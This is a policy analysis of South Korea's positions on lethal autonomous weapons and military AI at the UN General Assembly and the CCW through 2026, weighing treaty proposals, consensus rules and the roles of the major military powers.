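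A tank is military by nature, while a civilian pickup truck becomes a lawful target only through its use, for example when fighters are riding in it. Under the ICRC's rules, the munition near the town could therefore still attack tanks, within whatever limits the instrument set on time and area, even though it would kill the crews. It could not attack soldiers on foot or pickups carrying fighters. The joint draft articles would permit attacks on all three kinds of target if the munition were reliable enough and the attack met the other tests.

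The ICRC's strongest argument is that software can learn what a tank looks like, but whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on what that person is doing. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, becomes protected at that moment. A man with a rifle in a pickup may be a fighter or a farmer. A rule about categories is also easier to follow, and easier for outsiders to check, than a commander's own judgment of what was "adequate" or "excessive". It would not change much current practice either. In a March report, the ICRC (2026) noted that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC worries that these constraints are loosening as AI enters targeting and swarms develop.

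The best argument against the ban is that it would forbid some lawful attacks that endanger no civilian, such as one on enemy infantry in an empty valley. If only some governments accepted it, their enemies could keep the weapons. Existing law already applies to every country, including those that would never join a new treaty, so agreeing on a detailed interpretation of that law might do more good than a stricter treaty with big gaps in its membership. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of such weapons than most countries, told the expert group in August 2026 that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on whether states were ready to accept it.

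Korea's fortified border may have given it a reason of its own to support the joint draft. Article 3 lets commanders operate an autonomous weapon inside a specific military location to keep enemy forces out. That could cover an automated gun guarding a strip of the border, but the ICRC's proposal would forbid the gun to fire at soldiers. Korea did not make this argument in its submission.

The ICRC has the better argument when the targets are people or pickup trucks. The draft articles include the right questions about such targets, but the commander who wants to attack would answer them, using software whose error rate outsiders may never learn. It is harder to see what a new prohibition would add when the targets are missiles or warships at sea.

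### Did Korea ever choose?

Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) counted 58 submissions, of which 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument. A larger number, 47, supported prohibitions or regulations of some kind, and 12 mentioned the need to ban systems that target people. South Korea's submission fits the group of 47, but it doesn't call for a binding instrument or mention a ban on targeting people.

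Korea was just as careful in later papers. The Republic of Korea's *Working Paper* (2024), submitted that November while Cho was minister, welcomed the expert group's work on elements of an instrument and praised the chair's draft, but did not say whether the instrument should bind. A year later, after Cho had left office, the Republic of Korea's *Working paper* (2025) urged treaty parties to fulfil the group's mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". Korea was objecting to haste, not to a treaty, and did not say whose conclusion it meant. The remark may have been aimed at a group of states that had made a joint statement in September 2025 supporting the draft as a basis for moving forward.

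The joint documents also leave the question open. The 2022 principles provided for parties to keep considering "other possible measures", which could include a protocol. The draft articles could become that protocol, but with Article 7 in place, joining it would give a state very few new obligations.

On 31 August 2026, at the opening of the expert group's last session, Brazil spoke for 39 treaty parties, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Neither Korea nor any of the other ten sponsors of the 2025 draft articles was among the 39. Not joining did not amount to rejecting a treaty, and even Brazil's statement did not use the words "legally binding". But not joining put Korea with the governments that had spent three years restating existing law, while many others were ready to negotiate.

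## Why did South Korea take military AI to the General Assembly but want autonomous weapons kept in the CCW?

On 6 November 2024, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, adopted a resolution on military AI that South Korea had submitted with the Netherlands. Nine days later, with Cho still minister, the Republic of Korea (2024) called the CCW's expert group "the most appropriate forum" for developing rules on autonomous weapons in a paper for the CCW's parties. The First Committee decides by vote, so a majority can act there over the objections of Russia or the United States, which it cannot do in the CCW.

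South Korea does not seem to have explained why it treated the two subjects differently. The most likely explanation is that it was willing to discuss either one at the General Assembly, but wanted any rules on autonomous weapons to come from the CCW, where they would need the agreement of the major military powers.

### The Korean-Dutch resolution

The two governments began working on the resolution in early 2024, months before the Seoul summit, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024). The ministry presented the resolution as a continuation of their work on REAIM and as the first UN resolution specifically about military AI.

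General Assembly resolution 79/239 makes few demands. It affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning. It encourages states to hold exchanges on responsible use that include companies and academics, and to help developing countries voluntarily. The main practical step was a request to the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report a year later with a catalogue of "existing and emerging normative proposals". The Assembly did not set up a negotiating group or raise the question of a treaty.

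Such a text was easy to support. The committee adopted it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and on 24 December the full Assembly adopted it by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia, Iran and Israel had asked for votes, including on single paragraphs, but no paragraph drew more than two votes against, according to the record of the 2024 session's votes that Reaching Critical Will keeps. The 22 sponsors of the October draft included the United States and Austria, which disagreed over a treaty on autonomous weapons.

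The resolution acknowledges "national, regional, subregional and global efforts" but never names REAIM, whose Korean and Dutch summits are among those efforts. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria put forward in the same session, does mention the Seoul summit. Leaving REAIM out of the Korean-Dutch text may have made it easier for governments outside REAIM to vote yes, though neither sponsor gave that as a reason.

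The sponsors were careful not to compete with the CCW talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The text praises the "ongoing and valuable work" of the CCW expert group and asks the Secretary-General to seek views on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

Cho had left office by the time Korea and the Netherlands proposed a second resolution in 2025. Kim, Korea's deputy ambassador to the UN, introduced it on 6 November. In *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5* (2025), Kim told the First Committee that the committee had "an important role to play" on AI and international peace. Kim said the new element was a round of informal exchanges among states, part of a "step-by-step process", but didn't say what the process was meant to lead to. More than 60 states co-sponsored the text, but the United States, a sponsor in 2024, voted against it. The exchanges took place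 in Geneva in June 2026, and the UN adopted a Korean-Dutch resolution for the third year running that autumn, as the government site Korea.net reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

### Korea's vote on the Austrian resolution

South Korea supported, with reservations, Austria's proposal for talks on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) provided for two days of open consultations in New York in 2025. More than 60 UN members that had not joined the CCW could take part on equal terms, and participants could raise matters that the CCW's expert group had not discussed in detail. But the consultations had to proceed "in full complementarity" with the group and support its mandate. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Assembly did not order treaty negotiations because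 a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them.

Korea voted in favour on 2 December 2024, when the Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that the United States also voted in favour, so a yes vote is poor evidence that a government wanted a treaty. Korea was still more accommodating than its partners Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all co-sponsors of the draft articles, which abstained. Russia voted against, and its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the resolution's goal unacceptable.

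In its November 2024 paper, Korea said of the consultations only that it looked forward to a New York meeting that would help the expert group fulfil its mandate. For its detailed position, it referred the CCW's parties to an explanation of vote it had given jointly with other states. This was presumably the explanation delivered by the United States, the only group explanation on this resolution that Reaching Critical Will lists.

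The reasoning became clearer when the consultations opened on 12 May 2025, two months before Cho left office. Australia spoke for 21 states, including South Korea, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom but not the United States. In the text, the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the 21 governments said that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They argued that the group already had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise and offered the best chance of an outcome every state could accept. They saw the New York meeting as a way to inform other countries about the work in Geneva and invite them to join the CCW. South Korea also spoke in its own name that day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal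 Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

A government could join this statement without committing to oppose a treaty. France and Germany were among the 21 that joined, and by August 2026 both considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, which they wanted to do inside the CCW. Korea also defended the CCW as the forum but did not ask for negotiations.

In November 2025, four months after Cho's departure, the Republic of Korea (2025) went further and wrote that future discussions, not just those under the current mandate, should stay within the CCW. In the same paper, it warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". This concern was strange, because expert meetings had been going on for eleven years and the mandate, as reproduced by the United Nations (2025), asked the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", about six weeks later.

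Korea knew that the CCW was struggling. In the same paper, it expressed "deep regret" that the annual meeting of the CCW's parties had shrunk to a single day, and hoped for an end to the "political impasse". The meeting lasted only 31 minutes, with no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

### The military powers and the veto

The case for staying in the CCW is that rules on a weapon do little good unless the countries that build and use it accept them. Korea made this point on 8 September 2026 at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Korean delegate wanted "all major states" in the process so that the work would remain "practical, effective, and unified". The delegate also warned against fragmentation. Two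 forums might, for example, describe autonomous weapons differently, and each government could then follow whichever description suited its own weapons.

Singapore put the argument better at the same meeting. Its delegate shared the hope for binding rules and accepted that many would consider a legally binding instrument the "gold standard", but said such an instrument could hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Singapore suggested more detailed work on the legal, operational and technical disagreements first.

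But consensus also allows those same states to prevent any rules from being written. Human Rights Watch said India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used it to block proposals for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots wanted a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". Some governments agreed with at least part of this. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the general debate, records that on 7 September 2026 Panama complained that states were using consensus as a veto, and Sri Lanka said it should not be an obstacle to progress. The next day, the Philippines objected to treating the subject as a matter mainly for the great military powers.

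Expertise is the weakest argument for the CCW, because governments can send the same lawyers, engineers and officers to New York as to Geneva. Human Rights Watch argues that the Assembly would also give more room to questions the CCW has given too little attention, including ethics, human rights law and the danger of an arms race.

The point about participation is much stronger, because moving the talks would not make Russia or the United States accept the result. Campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions produced treaties outside the CCW in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia, China and South Korea joined neither. Each treaty nevertheless binds more than a hundred countries. Whether they count as successes depends on how much one values clear rules for many states compared with weaker rules that the most heavily armed states accept.

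Panama and Palestine raised a possible middle course under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets the parties convene a separate conference on new protocols. That would keep the work inside the treaty, as Korea wanted, without relying on the expert group. Korea didn't comment on the idea in either of its September statements.

### Does the difference in subject explain the two choices?

The forums that already existed explain much of Korea's position. Until 2024, states had discussed military AI as a whole only in groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. No treaty body was responsible for software that sorts intelligence or plans supply routes. The CCW, however, already had an expert group on autonomous weapons, with a mandate, a chair and a draft text. Korea could therefore reasonably say that it was filling a gap by taking military AI to the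 General Assembly and avoiding duplication by keeping autonomous weapons in the CCW.

But the two subjects overlap too much for this to be the whole explanation. In the preamble to their resolution, Korea and the Netherlands included AI in "weapons, weapon systems" and referred to human judgment and control over the use of force. A loitering munition that uses AI to recognise tanks is both an autonomous weapon and an application of military AI. The sponsors chose to exclude autonomous weapons from the focus of the Secretary-General's request, but not from the resolution as a whole.

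The more important difference is what each process might produce. A First Committee resolution that asks for reports and informal exchanges creates no obligations. A First Committee process on autonomous weapons could have led to treaty negotiations, which the Secretary-General was already urging states to conclude. Korea accepted two days of consultations in New York on the understanding that they would support the expert group, but it and 20 other governments objected to a separate process.

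This also helps explain why Korea insisted that the major states take part in work on autonomous weapons, yet continued with its own resolution on military AI after the United States came to oppose it. An exchange of views is still useful if one large country dislikes it, but limits on a weapon are worth much less if a country with thousands of those weapons refuses to take part.

A less charitable reading is that Korea wanted to avoid a binding treaty and that the CCW's consensus rule spared it from having to say so. In its papers, Korea defends the forum at length but never says whether the result should be binding. That fits this reading, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that only a universal agreement would work. Korea could have shown which explanation was right by asking for negotiations inside the CCW, as France and Germany were ready to do.

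### The test in 2026

The expert group finished its work early on 5 September 2026, with a result that defenders of consensus could count as a success. The group agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. States also agreed on the need for control and human judgment, on measures to reduce risk, and on responsibility for the weapons' use. Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States all welcomed the report.

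Reaching agreement had meant weakening the text. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) relays an anonymously sourced report that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours and removed wording that would have required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. On the record, Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had contained, and said the language on prohibitions was weaker too. The draft articles that Korea and the United States co-sponsored in 2023 had required adequate reliability, so on this point the consensus text fell below a standard Korea had proposed.

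Korea did not mention the deletions. Its ambassador called the agreed elements a "remarkable milestone" on 7 September, and its delegate said the next day that the group's success should give states confidence in reaching a "mutually acceptable outcome" on future discussions. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Austria said that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. India wanted deliberations to continue, and Russia wanted the group to remain a discussion forum. Korea's wording was vague enough to fit either position. Korea openly disagreed with Russia about observers, supporting their full participation, including that of civil society, while Russia wanted to restrict what campaign groups could say.

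Brazil and Ireland both said on 7 September that 47 states had backed the joint statement calling for negotiations based on the expert group's results. Brazil had delivered the statement during the group's last session. Neither delegate listed the 47 states, so it is unclear whether Korea was among them.

No record has been found of anything South Korea said in the expert group's 2026 sessions or at the review conference in November. Its position on the protocol most states wanted, and on the compromise that replaced it, is therefore unknown.

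Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. A clear majority then backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the text referred instead to a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols attached. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Farge reports that by Saturday morning the parties had settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, which left the instrument's legal force open.

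Korea was right that the CCW could keep the major powers in the talks, since both the United States and Russia accepted the September report and the November mandate. There is much less evidence that their participation will produce rules that constrain them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. If Russia means that, waiting for its consent will not lead to a substantive binding instrument, and more expert discussion will not help, because the obstacle is not a lack of understanding.

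Nobody has started treaty negotiations outside the CCW, so the claim that an outside process would take states "backwards" is still untested. Løvold thinks governments serious about the problem will now have to start such negotiations. Korea has never said how long it would wait for the CCW, or what result there would persuade it to try another forum.
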